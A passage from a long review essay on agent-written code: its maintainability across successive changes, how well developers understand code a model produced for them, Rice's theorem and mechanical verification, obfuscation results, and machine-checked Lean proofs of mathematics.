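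The clearest clue in the code was a change in how it handled bad input or errors. Where the agent's rewrite had made such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. A simple example might be a function that looks up a time limit in a program's settings:

```python
# a developer's version
return config.timeout

# an agent's version
return getattr(config, "timeout", None)
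```

If the settings contain no time limit, the first version stops with an error and the second returns None, Python's value for "nothing". Both pass if every test includes a time limit. Suppose a later task is to warn users about missing settings. An agent can catch the first version's error and show a warning, but the second version raises no error, so the program continues with None until something else goes wrong. Both lines are readable, so a reviewer could easily approve either.

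Differences like this explain only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues had a language model trace failures to their causes, and it linked only about a fifth to a change in input or error handling. Failures on agent code were also more likely when the agent's later edit to that code was longer than its edit to the human version.

### Hard to change, or already broken

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five coding systems, each with two models, on 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. The agents attempted every later task twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code, a drop almost the same as the average in CodeThread. All ten combinations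 of system and model did worse on their own code.

Unlike Patel and colleagues, they kept earlier changes that didn't work. In 68% of cases, the code an agent inherited from its own earlier work already failed tests for a previous task. The agents could not see these tests and were not asked to repair the failures. Only 1.9% of these runs ended with every test passing. In 28% of the failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so those failures have nothing to do with how the code was written.

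The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed its earlier tests. Agents then completed the new task without breaking the old ones 56.6% of the time on their own code and 54.3% of the time on the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage comes mostly from errors left by earlier agents, and that working agent code is about as good to build on as a developer's.

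That seems to contradict CodeThread, where agents did worse even though all the rewritten code passed its tests. The size of the tasks may explain some of the difference. In Pan's experiment, the developers' changes typically covered 17 lines in one file, and the typical project had fewer than 2,000 lines. In SWE-Bench Pro, which produced most of CodeThread's drop, the changes covered about five files on average. CodeThread's results fit this explanation, with an average drop of 4.1 points on bug fixes and 8.2 on refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). Pan's experiment also used newer models.

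Newer models that complete more tasks correctly should leave fewer broken features, so the effect Pan and colleagues measured will probably shrink. It is less clear whether people would have the same difficulties as agents. A developer might notice an inherited failure that an agent ignores, or take much longer to find their way around code that an agent can search in seconds. Patel and colleagues left out human maintainers because the experiment would have needed many developers.

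### What happens after many changes

Two or three changes may be too few for a poor design to matter. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them through three to eight stages. The instructions described only what the program should do, so the agents had to make their own design decisions and then build on them. In one problem, a tool that searches Python files must later handle five more programming languages. An agent that wrote rules for Python throughout the program would have to rewrite much of it.

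Orlanski and colleagues measured how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. They gave each function the weight

cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

and defined erosion as the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 12, and ten functions of 16 lines with complexity 3. The large function weighs 12 × 10 = 120 and each small one 3 × 4 = 12, so erosion is 120 out of 240, or 50%. If an agent adds every new feature as another branch in the large function, erosion rises. In one version of the search tool, a single function grew to 117 lines in this way.

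Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' programs were 2.0 times as eroded and had 2.3 times the share of redundant lines. The human projects also deteriorated less often and more slowly. Telling agents to write clean code improved their initial code but didn't slow the decline.

Newer models didn't always write tidier code. Average erosion was lower for GPT 5.5 (0.49) than for GPT 5.2 Codex (0.73), but higher for Claude Opus 4.7 (0.76) than for Opus 4.5 (0.70). These scores are again proxies, and CodeThread gives a reason not to rely on them too heavily. A more direct sign of difficulty is that the average cost of a stage more than doubled from the beginning of a problem to the end, although the agents changed a much smaller share of the code in later stages. The programs had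 also grown by then, so worse structure may be only part of the reason.

Records from real projects are harder to interpret. Many researchers measure how long code lasts before somebody changes it. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that agent-written files needed changes less often than human-written ones, and that people made about 83% of those changes. Other studies have found the opposite, or no difference.

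Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show why findings conflict on how long agent-written code lasts. They followed 854,139 lines from 215 projects and analyzed them in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to stay unchanged longer than human code. For Devin, which works on its own, the result depended on the method. Its lines changed sooner than human ones in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when the researchers treated each line as independent evidence, but in only three when they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) also found that agents differ more from one another than from people on several measures of quality and upkeep, so an average for "agent code" can hide the differences between them.

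Even a reliable survival rate would be weak evidence of maintainability. Code can go unchanged because it works well, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* acknowledges that its results cannot rule out the last two explanations.

The clearest warning from real projects comes from a study by He and colleagues, described by Borg and colleagues, of 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor. Development became much faster, but code complexity and the number of warnings from code checkers increased substantially.

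### Whether agents can clean up after themselves

Some of this deterioration might not matter if agents could restructure code as easily as they write it, but they tend to choose simple improvements. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), an agent received the general instruction to "improve maintainability". Renaming variables made up between 41% and 57% of its refactoring, and fewer than half of the runs improved the code's quality score. When a tool identified specific problems and their locations, the agent split up long functions much more often, but it also used more tokens and was more likely to break the program.

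*Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that refactoring by agents in public projects had a similarly modest benefit, with small but statistically significant reductions in the size and complexity of classes.

Good structure seems to help agents as well as people. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared cleaner and messier versions of the same code on 33 tasks. Agents finished as many tasks either way but left a smaller footprint when working on the cleaner code. *Disposable Implementations* (2026) describes an informal experiment by Edwards-Alexander on a 17,000-line Rust file written by an agent. After the file was refactored, an agent needed 83% fewer input tokens to make the same change. This is only one case, but clear boundaries probably let the agent skip irrelevant code, as they do for human readers.

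Agents also write documentation readily. In *Echoes of AI*, 79% of the developers with assistants added comments, compared with 54% of the others. But Borg and colleagues warn that superficial comments add bulk and can contradict the code if nobody updates them.

### Codebases that nobody reads line by line

Some teams no longer write any code by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that an OpenAI team built in five months with Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. The product has daily users inside the company and some outside testers, and the team estimates that building it took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the software author Martin Fowler's website, puts the product's size at more than a million lines. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code*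 reports that the team also adopted a rule of no human code reviews.

Reading a million lines takes 1,200 to 4,300 hours at the speeds measured for small methods with good names. To keep up over five months, the team would have needed one and a half to five people reading full-time. The real number would be higher, because reviewers also read code that agents later replace. The team could have reviewed everything, but it would have given up much of the time it saved.

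OpenAI's account shows that agents can build a product of this size and keep it running for five months. But OpenAI makes the agent, and five months is a short time for a large program. In Naur's compiler example, about ten years of additions by other programmers had made the original structure ineffective.

StrongDM, which builds security infrastructure, forbids people to write or review code in its "software factory", according to McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026). People supply specifications and scenarios that describe what the software should do, and agents write and revise the code until it satisfies them. Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration, connects this approach with the "Dark Factory", a term for the level of AI use at which no human looks at the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues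 that the approach inverts the way people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for that.

Under such a policy, running every scenario after every change should catch many of the broken features that caused most of the harm in Pan's study, because the agents there had no access to the tests. It would not catch a problem like the missing time limit unless someone had written a scenario without one. *Disposable Implementations* also raises the question of who decides whether a new version still does what it should if agents write both the program and its tests.

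Some developers might argue that code no longer needs to be maintainable, since an agent can always rewrite it from the specification. *Disposable Implementations* quotes Servile's objection that specifications precise enough for this "start looking suspiciously like code". A team might then spend as much effort maintaining the specification as it saved on the program.

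## How well developers understand code a model wrote for them

Writing a program forces its author to understand it, at least for a while. To write a loop, a programmer has to decide where it starts, when it stops and what it changes, and someone who gets one of these wrong usually has to find out why before the program will work. A developer who asks a model for the loop can skip these decisions. The code may be as clear as code a person would write, but the developer responsible for it may know little more about it than a stranger does. A team can now get a program's text without forming what Naur called its theory, the understanding that programmers build as they write it.

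### A debt of understanding

Many people call this missing understanding a debt, by analogy with technical debt, a metaphor Cunningham introduced in 1992. Developers who generate code save the time it takes to write, but they may have to spend some of it later understanding the code well enough to correct or extend it.

The terms "cognitive debt" and "comprehension debt" have no settled meaning yet. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) lists several uses. Kosmyna and colleagues applied "cognitive debt" to people who became less mentally engaged when they wrote essays with ChatGPT. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses it for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. A focus group run by van Heesch and colleagues saw it as the risk an organization takes when it accepts responsibility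 for software it doesn't fully understand. Ahmad prefers "comprehension debt" in a study of 621 student diaries, which describe habits such as accepting generated code as a black box. The trade press also uses this term, as in *The rise of “comprehension debt” in the age of AI coding* (Bailey, 2026).

Oertel and colleagues define individual cognitive debt as the gap between what a person understands about a system and what a particular task requires them to understand. This definition is narrower than most others, but researchers can measure the gap by giving people the task.

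### Hunting for errors in one's own code

Thirty-five people, ranging from undergraduates to professional developers, took part in an experiment run from the University of Rostock. Each person got three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They wrote one program by hand, produced another with the help of a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. Participants thought the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no special reason to memorize their code. They had to revise both programs until the code passed a set of tests.

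The researchers then planted four errors in each of the participant's two programs, and five in a correct program for the remaining task, which the participant had never seen. To see what such an error can look like, suppose an invoice program contains these lines:

```java
if (amount > 1000) discount = 0.10;
else if (amount > 500) discount = 0.05;
```

If someone deletes `else`, an order of 2,000 gets a 10% discount, which the next line cuts to 5%. A person who remembers writing `else` can spot the change immediately. Others have to trace an example or think about why the order of the lines matters. Participants could see the task description but could not run the code or look anything up.

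| | Self-written | Generated by chat | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Marked errors that were not errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

A statistical model produced the estimated times, adjusting for the task, the order and the participant's experience. The raw averages are higher, at 37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds. Participants clearly understood generated code better than code they had never seen, so they must learn something from prompting a model and checking its answers. The gap between self-written and generated code is less certain. Participants needed about 22% less time per error in their own code, but the uncertainty range is 1% to 38%.

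Memory accounts for much of that gap. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own programs and 34% of those they found in generated ones. They found the rest by other means, about 50 errors in their own code and about 74 in generated code. These numbers don't mean that they understood the generated code better, because they might have found some of the remembered errors by reasoning too. But they do suggest that the gap could narrow as people forget the details of what they wrote, since participants searched for errors in the same session as they programmed.

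Programming with the chat model saved participants about ten minutes on average (14 minutes 31 seconds, compared with 24 minutes 41 seconds without it), and searching the generated code for errors took only 30 seconds longer than searching their own. However, participants missed 28 of the 140 errors planted in generated code, compared with 16 of 140 in their own, and a single missed error in real software can easily take more than ten minutes to deal with.

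These figures are hard to apply to current practice. Each program was a single method, nobody used a coding agent, and the chat model was the fairly small Qwen3-32B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In ten trials, the model never solved the grade task on its first attempt from the description alone, so people who used it for that task had to work on the code themselves and probably learned from doing so. A stronger model would give them fewer reasons to look at its code, although Oertel and colleagues point out that the code might also be closer to what a developer expects.

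### Students who worked with an agent

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) did test an agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asking 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a 5 × 5 board. Half of the students had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic syntax help, so they worked more like people writing code by hand than like the chat group in the Rostock experiment. Afterward, students answered multiple-choice questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. The table shows their average percentage scores.

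| Question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70 | 79 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59 | 96 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63 | 86 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74 | 75 |

Students with an agent could barely recognize their own code, scoring close to the 50% expected from random guessing on the snippet questions. That is largely a failure of memory. The 23-point gap on the purpose of the code matters more, because explaining what code does is one test of understanding. But both groups were equally good at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent learn how their website behaves without learning the code behind it.

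All the students then had 20 minutes to extend the game, for example by adding a reset button, with only the syntax chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, apparently because two effects canceled out. The researchers estimate that the agent group gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less well. These estimates rest on correlations, because students can't be randomly assigned a level of understanding. If the estimates are roughly right, developers can keep extending generated code as long as its quality makes up for their weaker understanding of it.

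The maintenance experiment in *Echoes of AI* could not have detected this loss, because everyone in its second phase worked on a stranger's code.

### A new library and an existing codebase

Developers also need to understand the libraries their code uses. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. On a quiz about Trio that everyone took without AI, this group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks. They also weren't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

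The largest gap was on debugging questions. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think that resolving these errors taught people how Trio works. Five participants in the Rostock experiment similarly said that their own mistakes had taught them where to look for the planted ones. Anthropic says the Trio experiment also examined whether AI made developers less likely to understand code they had just written, but the quiz covered the library's concepts, not each person's own program.

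Two smaller experiments found no clear loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add a feature to an unfamiliar 3,818-line web application without GitHub Copilot, then add a similar feature with it. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the work in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests instead of 4.2. Their average score on questions about the application hardly changed: 7.3 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.9 without. The students always used Copilot second, after half an hour in the same code, so one might have expected their scores to rise. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer, but scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

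*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared people working with and without AI. Oertel and colleagues report that it found no major difference in comprehension among its 21 participants. But those who let the AI steer them did well only while they had it, and struggled when they had to understand code or apply what they had learned to a new task.

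Experiments with 15 and 21 people could easily miss a moderate effect. The type of code may also matter. Qiao and colleagues asked mostly about existing code, which the students had to learn by reading, whether or not Copilot wrote the new feature. The loss of understanding should be greatest for code that the developer would otherwise have written.

### Which habits go with better understanding

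In each of these experiments, some AI users understood much more than others. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the participants who had an AI assistant and grouped most of those participants by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
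| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The groups are very small, but the scores are far apart. Handing over all the coding saved only 2.5 minutes compared with asking about concepts. People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, so the benefit of writing code by hand seems to come from making the decisions rather than from typing.

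Qiao and colleagues saw a related pattern among the students using Copilot. Those with higher comprehension scores went from writing code back to inspecting it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the others. The lower-scoring students read Copilot's responses more than the program, and spent 24% of their time looking at those responses, compared with 8% for the higher-scoring students.

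Among students who used an agent, those who accepted its changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions about their code, while those who let the next prompt accept everything automatically averaged 62%. The chatbot group averaged about 84%. Students who translated the requirements into technical terms when writing prompts scored 74%, compared with 65% for those who copied them. In the Rostock experiment, people who copied more of the task description into their prompts, or kept more of the generated lines, took longer to find errors, and those who did both were especially slow.

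The results for explanations are less consistent. Asking questions was associated with high scores in Shen and Tamkin's study, but the six students who asked the agent to explain their project averaged only 64%. A question about specific code probably requires more thought than a request to "explain the whole project", though with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

All of this evidence is correlational because no researcher told participants which habit to adopt. Better programmers may work more carefully. Students who reviewed each file had scored higher on an earlier web programming test (71%) than those who accepted changes automatically (60%). Careful review was still associated with better results in an analysis that adjusted for this difference, but Balepur and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

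Developers seem to know when they have skipped the work of understanding generated code. In the Rostock experiment, 12 of 33 people rated their understanding of their own code higher than that of the generated code, three did the opposite, and the rest saw no difference. People who gave higher ratings tended to find errors faster. Ten people admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one of them called it "a problem for my future self". The students with an agent also recognized that they understood less, yet preferred it to the chatbot because it was quick and easy. Warning people about cognitive debt may therefore do little to change their behavior.

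### Large systems over months

Nobody appears to have measured how well developers understand a large system that agents have built for them over months. The experiments tested people shortly after they had worked on small programs, and Qiao et al. gave students a 3,818-line application that was mostly finished. Balepur et al. and Shen and Tamkin both leave long-term effects to future work.

The gap in understanding between generated and handwritten code might shrink over time, because people also forget code they wrote themselves. It could also grow, because a developer who has only approved an agent's changes may never have looked at much of the system. Participants in the Rostock experiment took 2.7 times as long per error in unseen code as in their own, and several expected the difference between generated and self-written code to increase with the size of the task.

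Industry reports support the same conclusion, but only weakly. The research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed the industry for Undo, a company that sells AI-powered tools for finding the causes of software failures. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), the survey found that agents had sped up code generation and moved the main bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. Undo has a commercial interest in that finding, and a survey about bottlenecks doesn't test how well developers understand the code.

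*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) offers a method that could help with longer studies. It combines developers' prompts, screen recordings and explanations after the task, and scores their understanding of the solution separately from their understanding of how they reached it. To measure the team-level debt that Storey describes, researchers would also have to test colleagues together. No single developer understood all of a large handwritten system, but each part usually had an author who once understood it. In a system built by agents, researchers would need to pick parts at random and check whether anyone on the team can explain them.

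## Rice's theorem and what can be checked without understanding

A developer may be able to check whether a program works without understanding it. Testing shows whether it works on the inputs tried, and a proof can show that it works on every input. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that limits how far anyone can automate such checks, though much of the checking can still be automated.

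### The theorem and its proof

A semantic property of a program depends only on what the program computes, meaning which output, if any, it returns for each input. "Sorts every list correctly" is a semantic property, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because a long program and a short one can compute the same thing. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property.

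The proof of Rice's theorem relies on an older result, that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program and input whether the program eventually finishes. Suppose a function could decide this. Someone could then write a new program that takes the text of another program and uses the function to check whether that program finishes when given its own text. The new program loops forever if the other program would finish, and stops if it would not. Given its own text, the new program would finish if and only if it didn't finish, so the function can't exist.

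Now suppose someone had a function `is_sorter` that could always tell whether a program sorts lists. To find out whether a program `a` finishes on an input `i`, they could write this:

```python
def t(xs):
    a(i)
    return sorted(xs)
```

The function t runs a on i, ignores the result, and then sorts its own list. It sorts every list if a finishes on i, but never reaches the sorting step if a runs forever. The answer from `is_sorter(t)` would therefore reveal whether a finishes on i. No algorithm can do that for every a and i, so `is_sorter` can't exist either.

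The same argument works for any other non-trivial semantic property. If a program that runs forever lacks the property, we replace `sorted(xs)` with code that has it. If such a program has the property, as with "never returns a negative number", we replace `sorted(xs)` with code that lacks it and swap the answers.

Rice's theorem applies to both handwritten and synthesized code, because its proof does not depend on who wrote the programs. It therefore gives no reason to think that synthesized code is harder to check.

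### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem is about a single algorithm that has to handle every program, so people can still settle the question for a particular program. For example, nobody knows whether the Collatz function from the first section always returns, but the theorem doesn't rule out a proof that it does. The theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's text, so a tool can always check whether a program contains a loop.

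A checker can also avoid the problem by sometimes answering "unknown". Type checkers, which prevent mistakes such as adding a number to text, reject any program they can't show to be safe, including some safe ones. A cautious tool would reject the program t unless it could show that a finishes.

Another option is to restrict the programming language. Programs without loops or recursion always finish, and if their inputs have a fixed size, a computer could in principle try every input. The same is true of a feed-forward neural network, in which each layer passes its results to the next and nothing loops back, once its weights are fixed and its inputs have finite precision. But there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades of gray, which is too many to try. Other methods are faster, but even for the most common type of network, deciding whether any input in a given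 range produces a given output is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary program on a real computer either, because the computer's memory is finite. This is no practical help, because one gigabyte of memory can be in about 2 to the power of eight billion different states. For both real programs and networks, the obstacle is the amount of computation that checking requires.

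Finally, a program can come with a proof. Finding a proof may take ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, since the checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. De Moura (2026) describes in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved that the code was correct for every input.

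### Certifying a sort with 13 tests

The following function sorts three numbers using the shortcut that AlphaDev found:

```python
def sort3(a, b, c):
    b, c = min(b, c), max(b, c)
    d = min(a, c)
    return min(a, b), max(b, d), max(a, c)
```

Someone who can't see why it works can still prove that it does. The function only compares numbers and passes them along, so its choices depend on the order of the inputs and not on their size. It treats 90, 5, 90 exactly as it treats 2, 1, 2. Three numbers can be in only 13 orders: one with all three equal, six with exactly two equal, and six with all three different. One test of each is therefore enough:

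- 1 1 1
- 1 1 2, 1 2 1, 2 1 1, 1 2 2, 2 1 2, 2 2 1
- 1 2 3, 1 3 2, 2 1 3, 2 3 1, 3 1 2, 3 2 1

The function sorts all 13 correctly, so it sorts any three numbers. If a maintainer deletes the first line of its body, five of the tests fail.

| Input | Output without the first line |
|---|---|
| 1 2 1 | 1 2 1 |
| 2 2 1 | 2 2 2 |
| 1 3 2 | 1 3 2 |
| 2 3 1 | 2 3 2 |
| 3 2 1 | 2 2 3 |

The second number is larger than the third in these five inputs but not in the other eight. A maintainer who knew nothing about the shortcut could learn from the failures what it assumes.

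The 13 tests prove nothing about a function that does more than compare its inputs. Adding `if a == 17: return c, b, a` would not change any of their results, but the function would then turn 17, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 17. A tool can rule this out by checking that the function's text contains only min, max and assignments.

Functions of this kind need even fewer tests. The documentation of djbsort (2026), a library for sorting integers, explains the 0-1 principle: if a program uses only min and max and correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones, it correctly sorts every list. If such a program put 27 before 18, it would also put a 1 before a 0 when every number in the input that is 27 or larger was replaced with 1 and every other number with 0. For three numbers, this leaves eight lists to test.

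### Comparing two loop-free programs

Few tasks are as easy to check as sorting, so the verifiers in superoptimizers such as STOKE usually compare the new code with the original. If neither program contains a loop, a tool can write each program's output as a formula in the bits of the input, then use an automatic solver to search for an input on which the two formulas differ. If the solver proves that there is none, the programs are equivalent.

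Take two ways of averaging the whole numbers a and b, rounding down:

```
(a + b) >> 1
(a & b) + ((a ^ b) >> 1)
```

Here `>> 1` halves a number and drops any remainder, `&` keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, and `^` keeps those that are 1 in only one of them. The first version can fail when every number has to fit in eight bits, even though it looks right. The largest possible value is then 255, so 200 + 100 wraps around to 44 and the first version returns 22. The second version looks strange, but it adds 64 and 86 and returns 150, which is correct.

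A solver that compared the two versions would find a pair of inputs, such as 200 and 100, for which they give different results. If the first version had a ninth bit for the sum, the solver would find no difference, which would prove the second version correct. A programmer could accept that result before working out why the second version works: a bit set in both numbers counts in full toward the average, and a bit set in only one counts half.

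With 8-bit numbers, a computer could try all 65,536 pairs. For 64-bit numbers there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, so the solver has to analyze the formulas instead, which can take very long for large programs. Loops are also difficult because a loop may run any number of times, so its formula has no fixed length unless the tool limits the number of rounds.

### From compiled code to a proof

The verification tools in djbsort limit the number of loop iterations by checking one array length at a time. They start from the compiled machine code, so they would also catch compiler bugs. The first tool unrolls the loops into a sequence of simple operations. The second rewrites that sequence using only min and max, and the third proves that the rewritten sequence sorts the array.

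The rewriting can greatly simplify the code. On a 32-bit ARM processor, putting two 64-bit numbers in order took about two dozen subtractions, shifts and comparisons. An early version of the rewriting tool didn't recognize the pattern and reported a failure, although the code was correct. After the developers added rules for it, the tool reduced those operations to one min and one max. A separate script uses a solver to confirm that the rules are valid.

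For 1,024 numbers, the 0-1 principle alone would require 2¹⁰²⁴ tests. The third tool avoids this by dividing the program into merges, each of which combines two sorted lists into one. Four tests are enough to check a merge of three numbers with five:

| First list | Second list |
|---|---|
| 0 1 2 | 3 4 5 6 7 |
| 0 1 7 | 2 3 4 5 6 |
| 0 6 7 | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 5 6 7 | 0 1 2 3 4 |

By a version of the 0-1 principle, a merge is correct if it works for all sorted lists of zeros and ones. A sorted list of three can contain zero to three ones and a sorted list of five zero to five, which makes 4 × 6 = 24 combinations. Each row of the table covers six of them. In the second row, for instance, counting every number from 7 up as a one gives a single one in the first list and none in the second. As the cutoff drops from 6 to 2, the second list gains another one at each step.

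On a large server, the tools verified four implementations at every length from 0 to 1,024 in 71 minutes. At the longest length, there are 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible arrays of 32-bit numbers.

This works because djbsort's programmers built their sorting method out of merges. For sorting networks in general, the best known tests take exponential time. If a synthesizer found a faster method for sorting 1,024 numbers, and that method had no such structure, people might be unable to read or verify it. Good structure helps the checker and the reader similarly, because each can deal with one part at a time.

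### What obfuscation theory adds

Some code is hard to understand even for someone with unlimited patience. For example, a program might store a scrambled version of a long random password, apply the same scrambling to whatever the user types, and compare the two. Each line is clear, but a reader can't tell which password the program accepts, because nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good scrambling function.

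An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its text reveals as little as possible. Ideally, a reader would learn nothing from the text that they couldn't learn by running the program. In 2001 Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. They constructed programs that output a secret when given a working copy of themselves. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can get the secret this way, but someone who can only send the program inputs has no copy to give it.

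Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2020 that a weaker guarantee is possible if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. If two programs have the same size and compute the same thing, no efficient method can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from, even if one has a clean design and the other is a tangle. A decompiler or a language model therefore could not recover the clean design, because the obfuscated code would look the same if there had never been one.

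These results show that people can't always understand explicit code, however hard they try. They don't show that synthesized programs are this hard to understand. Synthesizers aren't designed to hide how their programs work, and obfuscators with such guarantees produce programs far too slow for ordinary use.

### The specification still needs a reader

A checker compares a program with a specification, and somebody has to know that the specification is right. Suppose a team specifies sorting by requiring that no number in the output be larger than the next. A checker would then approve a function that always returns an empty list. The team also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

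De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, pointed out that a program is formal but what people want from it is informal, so the step from one to the other must be informal too. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, explain why a better tool can't remove this step. To check mechanically that a specification matches what people want, someone would first have to write what they want in a formal language, and then that text would need checking too. At some point a person has to read a formal statement and judge whether it means the right thing.

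De Millo and colleagues noted that specifications of real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves, and gave the example of the French national railroad's payroll, which used more than 3,000 pay rates. Checking such a program against its specification still leaves people with a text that is too long to read.

### Proofs that people have checked but not yet understood

Machine-found proofs in mathematics show how well checking without understanding can work, because the specification is usually much shorter than the proof. Lean uses a small program called a kernel to confirm every step of a proof. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the kernel as trusted and the proofs it checks as untrusted. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or a machine found it, and whether or not anyone can follow it.

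On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that Alpöge wrote the proof with Claude and released it as 17,374,215 lines of Lean with a four-page note. There was no paper, because Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines, and the organizations behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, had certified it, but nobody had yet written the argument out for human readers. Even at 810 lines an hour, the fastest rate in the experiment on variable names, one person would need more than ten years of full-time work to read it.

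People could trust the result because they could read the statement. The statement was Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had written years earlier for other purposes. Work on understanding the proof began immediately. Five days after the release, a rewrite proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of the original length. A 265-page guide for human readers also appeared, but it doesn't prove thirteen of the hypotheses it uses.

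Statements are not always this easy to trust. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but the Lean version also allows 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement but would reject any attempted proof. A misstatement that happened to be true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

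Xena also discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did, but a reader who saw the Lean file might assume so. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary from the same paper.

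The statement of a theorem can itself be long. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and the writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the most unusual groups.

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much people still have to read. For ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, the proofs were 379 times as large as the statements. But the statements used 218 custom definitions instead of Mathlib's versions, which many people have checked. One statement is only 223 lines long, yet judging it takes a specialist in a narrow branch of mathematics who also reads Lean. The project's records listed its review status as "agent-reviewed".

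Some institutions have started to ask for evidence of understanding separately. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video with every paper submitted for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the area. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to explain the main ideas on camera for 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The ability to explain the work is harder to fake than a correct proof, but an author could still rehearse a script without understanding it.

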